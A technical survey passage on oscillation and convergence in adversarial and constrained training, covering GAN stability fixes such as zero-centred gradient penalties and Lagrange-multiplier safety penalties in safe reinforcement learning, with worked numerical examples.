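Let the policy's step size be η and the enforcer's be τη. On xy, no value of τ brings the pair to the solution. With infinitely small steps, the circle becomes an ellipse that the pair follows forever. With finite simultaneous steps, each step multiplies the squared size of the ellipse by 1 + τη². This growth depends only on the product of the two step sizes, so slowing either side delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it. Fiez and Ratliff find the same for the Dirac-GAN, a GAN whose generator and discriminator have one parameter each, which oscillates at every τ unless regularisation gives the discriminator some curvature.

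A ratio helps once the faster side has curvature of its own. Suppose the enforcer has curvature c, so that f = xy − (c/2)y². The pair then follows

dx/dt = −y  and  dy/dt = τ(x − cy)

While the policy and enforcer still circle, their oscillations decay at the rate τc/2. With c = 0.2, that rate is 0.1 when τ = 1 and 1 when τ = 10. The policy's largest stable step stays at 0.2, so the extra damping does not require a smaller step in this range. At τ = 100 the circling stops. The enforcer then stays so close to its best reply, y = x/c, that the policy is in effect minimising x²/(2c) alone. Above τ = 100, convergence slows again, with the rate falling from 10 towards 5.

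Fiez and Ratliff prove a general version for points where the enforcer is at its best reply and no move by the policy would help it once the enforcer replies. If the curvatures at such a point are strict, there is a finite ratio above which GDA with small enough steps converges to it from nearby. Any other critical point that attracts GDA stops doing so above some finite ratio. Earlier work had shown this only as the ratio went to infinity. In one of Fiez and Ratliff's four-variable examples, the threshold is 2, and GDA circles the solution at exactly that ratio.

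The theorem can't be used to choose a ratio in advance, because calculating the threshold requires the Jacobian at the solution. It also applies only when training starts near the solution. Ha's guarantee, described in the previous section, is broader but requires a ratio on the order of κ², which may be far larger than the theorem's threshold.

In the GAN experiments, a moderate ratio worked best. On CIFAR-10, with the longest weight average, the FID was 22.4 at a ratio of 1, 18.5 at 2, 17.7 at 4 and 18.5 at 8. This matches the two-number game, where too high a ratio slows convergence. However, Fiez and Ratliff fixed the generator's learning rate, so increasing the ratio also raised the discriminator's. Some of the gain may have come from a better learning rate for the discriminator, regardless of the ratio. They also used an adaptive optimiser and a loss that is not zero-sum, which their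 theory does not strictly cover.

### Why a slow penalty is stable but permits longer violations

When the enforcer is a Lagrange multiplier, the roles of the fast and slow sides are reversed. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the enforcer has no curvature and any damping must come from the policy. If the policy has curvature a and the interaction strength is 1, the policy's largest stable step is a/τ as long as the updates still circle, where τ is the enforcer's learning speed divided by the policy's. With a = 0.2, the limit is 0.2 when both sides learn at the same speed, 0.02 when the enforcer is ten times faster, and 2 when it is ten times slower.

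Many convergence proofs for safe learning rest on a two-timescale argument, which takes this slowness to an extreme. If λ moves slowly enough, the policy has time to come close to its best reply before λ changes much. The best reply's score depends only on λ. Any fixed policy's score is a straight line in λ, and the best reply's score is the maximum of these lines, so it is bowl-shaped (convex). The dual update therefore moves λ down this bowl while the policy stays close to its best reply.

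The argument fails if the policy doesn't keep up with the penalty updates. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that solving for a near-optimal policy at every penalty update takes a lot of computation. When the policy is a neural network, its optimization problem is also non-convex, so training can only approximate the best reply.

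A slow multiplier also allows more unsafe behaviour during training. Because λ changes by K_I times the excess cost, raising it from 0 to the value it needs, λ*, takes a total excess of

λ*/K_I

less any shortfalls along the way. Suppose λ* is 2 and each update finds cost 50 over the limit. With K_I = 0.01, λ reaches 2 after 4 updates. With K_I = 0.001, it takes 40 updates and ten times the total violation. In a simulator this may only waste time, but on a physical robot the violations have consequences. Starting λ near its expected final value would shorten this phase, if the developer can estimate that value.

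Extragradient and optimistic updates are attractive here because they provide damping without requiring one side to be slow.

### Tests on language models

Zhou and colleagues tested extragradient on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, training each method for 10 passes through the data. A judge model preferred the best extragradient model's replies to the starting model's in 77.4% of comparisons. Mirror descent, a comparable method without the look-ahead, reached 72.8%. In direct comparisons, the extragradient models won 56–58% of the time. The judge model had also provided the training signal, so these figures measure success at the training game, and people might not prefer the same replies.

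The test gives little evidence of whether training settled, because Zhou and colleagues compared only the two best checkpoints from each run. For extragradient, these came from epochs 5 and 8, so the published comparison omits the last iterate, which their theorem is about. The theorem also requires a step size below 1/(2N), where N is the number of possible replies. A language model has so many possible replies that any usable step would far exceed this limit, and the guarantee would not apply. In their small simulations, mirror descent did about as well as extragradient when β was large, which suggests that strong regularisation leaves little circling for extragradient's look-ahead step to damp.

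*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies optimistic updates to a similar game. Its measure of error is the duality gap, which is zero at a saddle point and grows with what either side could gain by changing its strategy alone. After T rounds, the bound on the gap is proportional to 1/T, compared with 1/√T without optimism. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat replies, the method beat the strongest competitor by a relative 21.2% with Mistral-Instruct and 9.9% with Llama-3-8B. But the bound applies to the average of all the policies, and the benchmark tested only the last one. The benchmark gains show that the method is useful, but not that it works by damping a cycle.

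In both of these games, the policy plays against a copy of itself. Li and colleagues come closer to safety enforcement, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a multiplier that penalises harmful replies. They prove that optimistic updates on both sides bring the last iterate to within a distance of the solution that depends on estimation errors. In their language model experiment, however, only the multiplier's update is optimistic, and the policy's is standard. On xy, optimism on one side is enough if the multiplier responds to the policy's newest value, because the squared distance to the solution is then multiplied by about 1 − η² at each step.

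They also give a toy example with two possible replies, in which the plain method doesn't converge but the optimistic one does. For their step sizes, a calculation near the solution shows that the plain method spirals outwards if the policy and multiplier are updated simultaneously, but converges if the multiplier is updated second, using the new policy. Alternating the updates would therefore fix this example without extra computation.

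With the 7-billion-parameter model, the optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher than the plain version on both helpfulness and safety. Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes large enough to destabilise the plain method. The experiment therefore suggests that optimism widens the range of usable step sizes, but it does not show whether optimism would beat the plain method when the plain method's step sizes are well chosen.

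## What did GAN training reveal about a learned judge?

A GAN's discriminator can change both what it penalises and how heavily, whereas a penalty weight only scales a fixed cost function. When the generator removes one flaw, further training can lead the discriminator to penalise another.

Let D(x) be the discriminator's score for a sample x, with higher scores for samples that look fake. The two networks play over

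L = average of f(D(x)) over generated samples + average of f(−D(x)) over real samples

where f(t) = −ln(1 + e^(−t)) in the original GAN. The discriminator raises L by scoring generated samples high and real ones low. The generator lowers L by producing samples with low scores. If both networks are flexible enough, the only equilibrium is a generator that reproduces the data exactly and a discriminator that gives all of the data a score of 0.

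### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced this game to two numbers. All the real data sit at 0, the generator always produces the number θ, and the discriminator's score is a straight line, D(x) = ψx. They call it the Dirac-GAN, after the distribution that puts all its probability on one point. Real data always score 0, so L = f(θψ) + f(0). With infinitely small steps, the two sides follow

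dθ/dt = −f′(θψ) ψ  and  dψ/dt = f′(θψ) θ

These are the equations of the game xy multiplied by the factor f′, which changes only the speed, so θ² + ψ² stays constant and the pair circles forever. At the solution, f′(0) = ½, so the Jacobian has rows (0, −½) and (½, 0), and its eigenvalues are ±i/2. Their real part is zero, so there is no damping. A lap near the solution takes about 12.6 units of time.

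If θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0, the discriminator learns an upward slope, which pushes θ down towards the data. The slope keeps growing as long as θ is positive, so it is steepest just as θ reaches 0, and it pushes θ below 0. Nothing flattens the slope while the generator is correct, because a line through 0 gives the real data a score of 0 however steep it is.

Extra discriminator steps don't fix this. Mescheder and colleagues show that when the two sides take turns, the eigenvalues of the update have magnitude 1, whether the discriminator takes one step per generator step or five. The pair neither approaches the solution nor moves away from it, unless the steps are large enough to make it diverge.

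The common variant of the GAN game, which is not zero-sum, has the same eigenvalues. With infinitely small steps it does converge, but extremely slowly. Starting at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium, the pair needs about 63 laps to get ten times closer and about 6,400 to get a hundred times closer. Finite steps prevent even this slow convergence. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, the outward push balances the inward drift at a distance of about 0.45, and the pair keeps circling there.

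### Penalising the discriminator's slope

A gradient penalty charges the discriminator for steepness, meaning how fast its score changes as the sample changes. In the Dirac-GAN the steepness is ψ everywhere, so the penalty is (γ/2)ψ², where γ sets its strength. The discriminator then follows

dψ/dt = f′(θψ) θ − γψ

The penalty gives the enforcer curvature of its own, which is enough to damp both sides. The eigenvalues become

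−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

| γ | Eigenvalues | Motion near the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles forever |
| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | Spirals in |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | Approaches without turning |
| 5 | −0.05 and −4.95 | Approaches without turning, but ten times more slowly |

Adding noise with standard deviation σ to both real and generated samples has the same effect, and the eigenvalues match those for a penalty of γ = σ²/2. The noise spreads the real data to both sides of 0, so a steep line misclassifies some of it.

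Several popular methods still fail on the Dirac-GAN. The Wasserstein GAN uses f(t) = t and caps the discriminator's slope. If the cap is 1, the best slope is 1 for every positive θ and −1 for every negative θ. A discriminator that takes a fixed number of steps per generator step can't follow this jump as θ crosses 0. WGAN-GP replaces the cap with a penalty that pulls the steepness towards 1, so the discriminator keeps pushing a generator that is already correct. DRAGAN, whose penalty also has a target above zero, fails too. Only a zero-centred penalty, which pulls the slope towards 0, lets the discriminator go flat at the solution.

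Consensus optimisation, which penalises both networks for the size of their gradients, converges here. But it can create new resting points that are not solutions, much as extragradient can hold a pair at the wrong point.

WGAN-GP nevertheless worked well in practice, as Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), which introduced the method, compared it with DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, on CIFAR-10 photographs. WGAN-GP took longer to reach a good image score, but its score was steadier once it levelled off. This is consistent with the theory, because the two networks can circle so close to a solution that the images barely change.

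### Why one proof finds stability and another finds circling

*Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2017), published a year before the Dirac-GAN, proved that standard GAN training converges without any penalty if it starts near a solution. At a solution the discriminator is flat, so every generator gets the same score and the generator has no curvature of its own. All the damping must therefore come from the discriminator, whose curvature is proportional to −f″(0) multiplied by a measure of how strongly its weights affect its scores on real data.

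The proof needs four conditions:

- The generator matches the data exactly, and the discriminator gives all of the data a score of 0.
- f″(0) is negative and f′(0) is not zero.
- Any direction in which the curvature vanishes leads only to equivalent solutions.
- Every generator close to the solution produces samples in the same region as the real data.

The Wasserstein GAN fails the second condition because f(t) = t has no curvature. In one of Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, the real data and the generator's random input are both uniform between −1 and 1, the generator multiplies its input by a, and the discriminator's score is wx². The solution is a = 1 and w = 0. With the standard f, the eigenvalues of the linearized training dynamics at that point are −0.05 ± 0.33i, so the generator and discriminator settle into the solution when they start near it. With the Wasserstein f, the eigenvalues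 are ±0.67i, and the two circle the solution without reaching it.

The fourth condition excludes the Dirac-GAN from this proof. In the Dirac-GAN, a generator with θ = 0.01 puts all its samples where there are no real data. The discriminator can change its slope without changing its score on any real sample, so its curvature is zero. In the wx² example, by contrast, changing w changes the score of almost every real sample.

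That example doesn't strictly meet the fourth condition either, since a generator with a = 1.01 produces some samples just outside the data. Nagarajan and Kolter cover such cases with a relaxed version of the condition. Under it, any change to the discriminator that keeps the scores of real data at 0 must also keep the scores of samples from nearby generators at 0. The Dirac-GAN violates this version too.

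Mescheder and colleagues argue that the Dirac-GAN is closer to practice because natural images probably occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. A small spread around that surface damps the swings only slightly. If the real and generated samples of the Dirac-GAN both had a standard deviation of 0.1, the swings would take about 22 laps to halve, and the largest stable step would be 0.02.

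They also prove that a zero-centred penalty restores local convergence in general GANs with thin data, if the generator can reproduce the data. The penalty applies to the discriminator's slope at either real samples (R1) or generated samples (R2). In their experiments, unpenalised training quickly led to mode collapse on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and on large celebrity portraits. R1 made training stable on both.

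### Learning rates and slope limits

Other fixes came from practice as much as from theory. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, gave the generator and discriminator separate learning rates. Their convergence theorem assumes that the discriminator would settle at some point if the generator were held fixed, and that this point moves smoothly as the generator changes. The Dirac-GAN, which circles at any ratio of the two rates, doesn't meet this assumption. When θ is not 0, a steeper line always separates the samples better, so the discriminator has no point at which to settle.

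Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, limited how steeply the discriminator's output can change anywhere, including far from any sample. They divide each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If a layer can triple a difference, they divide its weights by 3. No layer can then stretch a difference, so neither can the whole network.

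The table gives FID scores, where lower is better. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the networks and training schedules differ between rows.

| Fix | Images | FID without it | FID with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two learning rates, on DCGAN | CelebA faces | 21.4 | 12.5 |
| Two learning rates, on DCGAN | CIFAR-10 | 37.7 | 36.9 |
| Two learning rates, on WGAN-GP | LSUN bedrooms | 20.5 | 9.5 |
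| Spectral normalisation, in place of WGAN-GP | CIFAR-10 | 40.2 | 29.3 |

The gain from two learning rates ranges from large to negligible. When Heusel and colleagues used two rates in a small GAN that wrote short strings of characters, a measure of the distance between its text and real text fell only from 0.38 to 0.35. On CelebA, the generator's learning rate was 50 times the discriminator's, which is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that a fast discriminator keeps up with a slow generator. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate doesn't directly measure how much one network disturbs the other. If so, the CelebA experiment mainly supports tuning the two rates separately.

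Spectral normalisation made GAN training less sensitive to the choice of settings. Miyato and colleagues tried six combinations of learning rate, momentum and discriminator steps. WGAN-GP failed with the three most aggressive combinations, while spectral normalisation was fairly robust to them. On ImageNet, a GAN with no normalisation collapsed at the start of training, while a spectrally normalised one produced recognisable images. Another method, which pushes each layer to stretch all differences equally, had an FID of 29.0 on CIFAR-10, about the same as spectral normalisation.

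Limiting the discriminator's slope stops it from pushing the generator too hard. Unlike a zero-centred penalty, the limit doesn't flatten the slope once the generator matches the data, so it would not damp the Dirac-GAN's oscillations.

### R3GAN and later work

*Stabilizing GANs' Training with Brownian Motion Controller* (2023) applied a method from control theory to the Dirac-GAN and proved that it makes the Dirac-GAN converge exponentially from any starting point. The zero-centred penalty has had more influence on full-size image GANs.

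Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combined R1 and R2 with a relativistic loss, which scores each generated sample against a real one:

L = average of f(D(generated) − D(real)) over pairs of samples

The paired loss and the penalty address different failures. The original loss scores real and generated samples separately, so the generator can do well by moving all its samples just past a single boundary, which makes them less varied. The paired loss prevents this, but Huang and colleagues prove that it doesn't always converge without the penalty.

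One experiment tested the losses and penalties on images made by combining three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations. With R1 alone, training diverged quickly under both the original and the paired loss. Adding R2 made training stable under both. The generator then produced 693 of the combinations with the original loss and all 1,000 with the paired loss.

The failure of R1 alone shows a limit of the local theory, which had shown that either penalty is enough near a solution. Early in training, generated images are far from real ones, so a penalty at the real images has little effect on the discriminator's slope at the generated ones. That slope exploded in the failed runs, and varying the strength of R1 from 0.1 to 100 didn't prevent it.

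The stable loss let Huang and colleagues drop many training tricks and build R3GAN, a simpler network with modern components. On FFHQ, a set of face photographs, it reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading earlier GAN. In shorter runs, removing StyleGAN2's special features raised its FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and the modern architecture then brought it down to 7.05. Better damping did little to improve the images directly, and mattered more because it made other improvements possible. R3GAN also trains without momentum, consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding that momentum usually narrows the range of stable step sizes. Huang and colleagues had not tested R3GAN on high-resolution ImageNet or on generating images from text.

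*RAF* (2026) later applied the same loss and penalties to speech synthesis, and *RelA-Diffusion* (2026) applied them to producing PET scans from MRI scans. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, still lists added noise and zero-centred penalties as the two ways to ensure local convergence.

The penalties require a lot of computation because training must differentiate a quantity that is already a derivative. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) reduces this computation by estimating the slope from the scores of nearby points. It also adds a term that keeps the scores centred, because the paired loss depends only on differences between scores and would not stop all the scores from drifting together. *AgentGarten* (2026) computes the penalties exactly but trains only a small final part of the discriminator on top of a frozen network. Freezing most of the network also restricts what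 the discriminator can learn to penalise.

### When a discriminator supplies a policy's reward

An image generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel, but a policy that controls a robot or writes text usually receives only a score for what it did.

Adversarial imitation learning is the older use of such a score. An expert demonstrates a task, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's actions in each situation from the policy's. The policy then learns by reinforcement learning, earning a higher reward for actions that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. Ho and Ermon introduced a well-known version of this method in 2016, and Miyato and colleagues mention it among the early applications of GANs. Damani and colleagues apply the idea to language models by combining a discriminator with a checker.

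The link between overlap and damping carries over to these policies. Take a language model with two possible replies, each of which humans write half the time. Suppose the policy adjusts its probabilities directly and the discriminator has a separate score for each reply. With the original GAN loss, the eigenvalues for the swing between the two replies are −0.125 ± 0.70i, so the policy and discriminator settle without any penalty. Because the policy and the humans write the same replies, any non-zero score is wrong about some human text, which pulls the scores back towards 0.

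Overlap also determines whether a faster discriminator helps. Making the discriminator five times as fast raises the rate of decay from 0.125 to 0.625 in the two-reply game, but adds no damping in the Dirac-GAN. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses several discriminator steps per policy update, which could therefore steady training or only speed up the circling.

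Real language models probably fall between these cases. A language model gives every reply some probability, so its output formally overlaps with human text. But long replies almost never repeat, so a limited training set contains almost no replies common to both sources, and a discriminator can separate them by details that happen to differ in that set. Demonstrations by a precise expert raise the same problem, because the expert takes nearly the same action every time.

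The gradient penalty carries over less well. It fits a robot's positions and forces, which vary continuously, but text has no samples between one word and the next. A trainer can penalise the slope of the score across the words' numerical representations, but the policy responds to differences in score between whole replies. Penalising the size of the scores avoids this mismatch. In the two-reply game, adding (γ/2)D² for each reply with γ = 1 also raises the rate of decay to 0.625, but we can't tell from such a small game whether the same penalty would help a large model.

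A second difference is the goal. An image generator should match the data, so training should end with a flat discriminator. Damani and colleagues also want correct answers, and the best policy for their combined reward need not write exactly as humans do. The discriminator may then need to keep a slope at the solution, which a strong zero-centred gradient penalty would weaken.

Language model developers more often use a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which replies people prefer. Some retrain it on the policy's latest replies as training proceeds. This resembles a GAN, but the two models learn different targets. For a fixed generator, as Miyato and colleagues write out, the best discriminator's estimate that a sample is real is

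frequency in the data / (frequency in the data + frequency from the generator)

If humans write a reply 1% of the time and the policy writes it 3% of the time, the discriminator's correct estimate of the probability that a human wrote it is 0.25. If the policy starts writing it only 1% of the time, the correct estimate rises to 0.5. A discriminator must therefore keep revising its scores as the policy changes, whereas people's preference between two replies doesn't depend on how often the policy writes them.

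Retraining a reward model therefore corrects its errors about a fairly stable target, and the training loop does not inherently circle as the Dirac-GAN does. Circling can still arise if developers discard old comparisons, because the reward model may then stop penalizing a flaw that the policy no longer shows, and the policy can return to it.

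## Why does a learned safety penalty overshoot its limit?

A Lagrange multiplier is a much simpler enforcer than a discriminator, but it still overshoots. The reason lies in the dual update:

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (J_C − d))

Suppose the limit d is 200, K_I is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. If the measured cost J_C is 260, 240, 220 and 200 over four updates, λ rises to 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2. It peaks just as cost returns to the limit, as in the Doggo run. If cost then drops to 180, λ falls only to 1.0, which is still a higher penalty weight than the 0.6 that followed the cost of 260.

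Engineers call this integral control because the response depends on the accumulated error rather than the present error. Stooke and colleagues recognise Doggo's 90-degree lag as typical of a badly tuned integral controller, since the running total of a wave peaks a quarter of a cycle after the wave does. Accumulation is still useful because the penalty usually has to be positive at the solution, where the excess is zero. A penalty proportional to the present excess would be zero there.

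### A weight on a spring

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, showed that a learner and its multiplier behave like a damped oscillator. Their equations allow any number of parameters, but one is enough to show the effect. Let x be both the policy's only parameter and its cost, and let its reward be x − ax²/2. With infinitely small steps, the policy and the multiplier follow

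dx/dt = 1 − ax − λ  and  dλ/dt = K_I (x − d)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²x/dt² + a dx/dt + K_I (x − d) = 0

The same equation describes a weight on a spring, with K_I as the spring's stiffness and a, the curvature of the reward, as the friction. The weight swings back and forth when the damping ratio, a/(2√K_I), is below 1.

If a = 0.2 and the limit d is 1, cost would settle at 5 without a penalty, and holding it at 1 requires λ = 0.8. λ can't go below zero, so it stays at zero while cost is below the limit and starts from rest when cost crosses it. With K_I = 1, the damping ratio is 0.1, and from this start λ overshoots 0.8 by about 73%, peaking at 1.38. Cost climbs to 1.69, returns to 1 as λ peaks, and falls to 0.50 before rising again. Each swing is 73% as large as the one before.

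| K_I | Damping ratio | Highest λ (0.8 needed) | Worst excess cost | Total excess over the run | Time per full swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.80 | 2.94 | 80 | No swings |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 12 | 20.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.52 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

A larger K_I makes the oscillation between policy and penalty less damped, but it also shrinks the violations. Cost crosses the limit at a speed of 0.8 for every K_I, and a larger K_I stops the rise sooner, so the worst excess is roughly 0.8/√K_I. The run with no oscillation is by far the least safe, because λ takes so long to reach 0.8. A smooth cost curve is therefore poor evidence that training did little harm.

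Above K_I = 0.01, the swings halve in size about every 7 units of time regardless of K_I, but they become more frequent as K_I increases. Platt and Barr report that a stronger constraint generally also lengthens the time to convergence. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* describes a hardware circuit built on the same method. Its voltages also oscillated around their target when the designers raised the constraint force.

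With many parameters, a matrix replaces the scalar a. This matrix is the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. Platt and Barr prove that the pair satisfies the constraint if the matrix damps motion in every direction and the variables stay bounded. One of their examples, recovering a codeword from a noisy signal, lacked that damping. Its objective was linear, so it supplied no curvature, and the plain method oscillated without decay. Adding a quadratic penalty on the violation stopped the oscillation at any strength from 0.02 to 2.0.

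### What faster penalties did in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested a wide range of K_I values in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and ran each setting four times. The tasks were a point-like robot heading for goals (cost limit 25), a car pressing buttons (50), and the Doggo robot heading for goals (50) and pressing buttons (200). Without a penalty, the same learning algorithm far exceeded all four limits.

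On Doggo's goal task, the swings in cost became smaller and shorter as K_I rose, as the spring model predicts, and eventually disappeared. But the largest values of K_I reduced the reward. To see why, Stooke and colleagues compared K_I = 0.001 with K_I = 0.1 on the button task. The larger value removed the swings in cost, but λ jumped between extremes during the first 500 updates, and the policy ended with less reward.

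The jumps in λ reduce reward because a larger λ gives reward less weight in the policy's objective. Stooke and colleagues divide this objective by 1 + λ to keep the policy's step size steady, so reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). Under the plain dual update with K_I = 0.1, a measured cost 20 above the limit adds 2 to λ, which can raise the weight on cost from 0 to 67% in one update. When λ is 99, the weight on reward is 1%, and a policy under such a penalty learns almost nothing about its task in many of its updates.

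The spring model doesn't have this drawback because it assumes infinitely small steps. With finite steps, the stability limit on step size described earlier is a/K_I, which falls to 0.002 at K_I = 100. Larger steps make the swings grow until λ reaches zero, which is one plausible explanation for the jumps. Cost can stay fairly steady during these swings because the learning algorithm limits how far the policy moves in one update.

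Four runs per setting are few, and the best K_I depends on the task.

### Late and noisy readings of cost

The model also assumes that the multiplier is updated using the exact current cost. In the Safety Gym experiments, each update used 128 time steps from each of 104 parallel simulations, while an episode lasted 1,000 steps. Only about 13 episodes therefore finished per update. Each had begun about eight updates earlier, so most of the measured cost came from policies that training had already replaced.

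A delay of T in the readings reduces the damping in the spring equation from a to roughly a − K_I T. With a = 0.2 and K_I = 1, a delay of 0.2 cancels the damping, so a run that would otherwise settle never settles. That delay is about 3% of the oscillation period of 6.3. With K_I = 100, the tolerable delay is a hundred times shorter.

Noise also matters because the dual update adds K_I times every error to λ, including errors that come from a few unlucky episodes. These chance errors mostly cancel if λ changes slowly enough to average over many readings. If λ changes quickly, each one shifts the penalty, and the policy reacts to a violation that may not have happened.

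Inaccurate estimates can cause the same problem when an algorithm learns from stored experience. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that data from earlier policies bias the estimated cost of the current one. The errors make λ fluctuate, which changes the policy again before the estimates have adjusted to its last change.

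### Windup and the floor at zero

Windup is the accumulation of error while the policy can't respond to the penalty quickly enough, or at all. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. The policy must stay safe with a probability of 99.9%, and the multiplier accumulates the shortfall. A policy that is safe 60% of the time adds 0.399 to the total at each update. But no policy can be more than 100% safe, so the total can fall by at most 0.001 per update, and undoing ten updates at 60% takes 3,990 updates at 100%.

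Peng and colleagues tested this in a simulation of one car following another, starting from five deliberately unsafe policies. With unrestricted accumulation, the policy soon became 100% safe but then stayed overcautious and earned little reward. Pausing the accumulation during large shortfalls prevented this. With a target of 90% and ordinary starting policies, the plain multiplier oscillated instead. The penalty probably didn't stay high because the lower target lets the accumulated total fall up to a hundred times faster.

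Ordinary cost limits have the same asymmetry. Cost cannot go below zero, so λ can fall by at most K_I d per update, where d is the limit, but there is no such bound on how much it can rise. If the limit is zero, λ never falls.

The floor at zero prevents windup in the other direction. Without a floor, *SPPID* (2026) explains, the accumulated total keeps falling for as long as the policy is safe. Suppose cost stays 50 below the limit for 100 updates and K_I is 0.01. The total drops by 50. If a program clips only the penalty and not the total, cost must then stay 50 above the limit for another 100 updates before the penalty becomes positive. The usual dual update avoids this because it clips λ itself. *SPPID* feeds the clipped value back into the total, and *BCPPO* (2026) stops accumulating when λ is at its floor or cap and the error would push it further. *BCPPO* notes that its rule only prevents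 windup and doesn't prove that training converges.

Clipping also has a drawback, because λ no longer reflects earlier violations once it reaches zero. If the policy later finds a more rewarding but riskier way to do its task, the penalty has to grow from zero again.

### How high λ has to climb

Raising λ from zero to its final value λ* takes a total violation of at least λ*/K_I, so the size of λ* matters as much as how fast λ adapts. At the solution, λ* equals the reward the policy would gain from one more unit of permitted cost.

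Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this exchange rate varies. On eight tasks, they trained policies at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 and plotted reward against cost. The best λ differed greatly between tasks, and the slope of the curve often changed with the limit. They also trained with the dual update ten times at each of two cost limits, 10 and 25. When a point robot had to reach goals among hazards, its reward rose from 6.6 at the lower limit to 22.8 at the higher one, or about one unit of reward per extra unit of allowed cost. When the robot had to circle inside a boundary, its reward was about the same at both limits (42.4 and 41.8). A K_I that suits one of these tasks may be a poor choice for the other.

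In the last 5% of training, average costs under the dual update were near or below the limit on four navigation tasks: 7.8 to 9.6 for a limit of 10, and 19.9 to 26.7 for a limit of 25. These averages give little information about violations earlier in training.

The scale of the reward also matters. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes λ* ten times larger. Stooke and colleagues found that if K_I stayed the same, training then behaved as if K_I had been divided by ten. They largely removed this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Learning curves then nearly coincided for rewards that differed by a factor of 100.

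A penalty's learning rate can be a poor guide to how fast the penalty changes, because the optimiser also matters. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a library for safe reinforcement learning, gives an example with a limit of 25, a starting λ of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. Under the plain dual update, a cost of 50 would raise λ by 0.875 in one step. Adam, which rescales each step, would raise it by only about 0.035 at first, whether the cost was 50 or 26. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to a similar library, lists the optimiser as a separate setting. It describes overshoot as a known problem and warns that a high starting λ or learning rate can reduce reward, while low values can lead to violations.

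### Limits that no policy can meet

If the safest possible policy has a cost of 30 and the limit is 25, the cost always exceeds the limit by at least 5. With K_I = 0.01, λ then rises by at least 0.05 per update. After 3,000 updates, about as many as in the Safety Gym runs, it exceeds 150. Reward then has less than 1% of the weight in the rescaled objective, and the policy has nearly stopped learning its task. Platt and Barr describe the same effect with two contradictory constraints, x = 0 and x = 1, whose multipliers grow without bound. They suggest capping the multipliers, which stops the growth, but the policy still can't meet the limit.

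Standard analyses exclude this case by assuming the Slater condition, which *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) states as the existence of a policy that stays strictly below every limit. If some policy stays 5 below the limit and earns 20 less reward than the best safe policy, then λ* can be at most 20/5 = 4. If it stays only 0.1 below for the same loss of reward, the bound rises to 200. A limit that is barely achievable can therefore require a very high penalty, and training has to accumulate many violations to reach it.

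### A separate penalty for every state

A single λ controls only the total cost of an episode, so a policy can be overcautious in safe places and reckless in dangerous ones. Some methods instead train a network that takes the current state, such as a robot's position and speed, and outputs a λ for that state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* examines why these networks oscillate even more than a single λ does.

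An update for one state changes the network's weights, and so its output for similar states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazardous state has an excess of 1, a nearby safe state has an excess of −0.2, and 80% of each state's update carries over to the other. The safe state's multiplier should fall by 0.2 K_I, but it rises by 0.6 K_I because the hazardous state's update adds 0.8 K_I. The network can also forget the penalty for a hazard that is still there. When the policy learns to avoid the hazard, the training data contain fewer examples of it, and updates for other states can erase the penalty.

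The paper proposes a method called ALaM, which adds a quadratic penalty on violations that responds immediately and supplies curvature. ALaM also calculates the value each state's multiplier should take next and trains the network to reproduce those values, whereas ordinary gradient steps on the weights only move the outputs in roughly the right direction, by amounts that depend on the network's structure.

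On eight simulated robot tasks with five runs each, the ordinary multiplier network oscillated strongly, while ALaM trained steadily and balanced reward and safety better. The oscillations grew when ALaM's quadratic penalty was kept but the multiplier was trained with ordinary gradient steps, so the way the network learns matters in addition to the curvature the penalty adds. In maps of the learned penalties at high speeds, the ordinary network penalized nearly every position as dangerous, whereas ALaM's penalties still distinguished hazards from open space.

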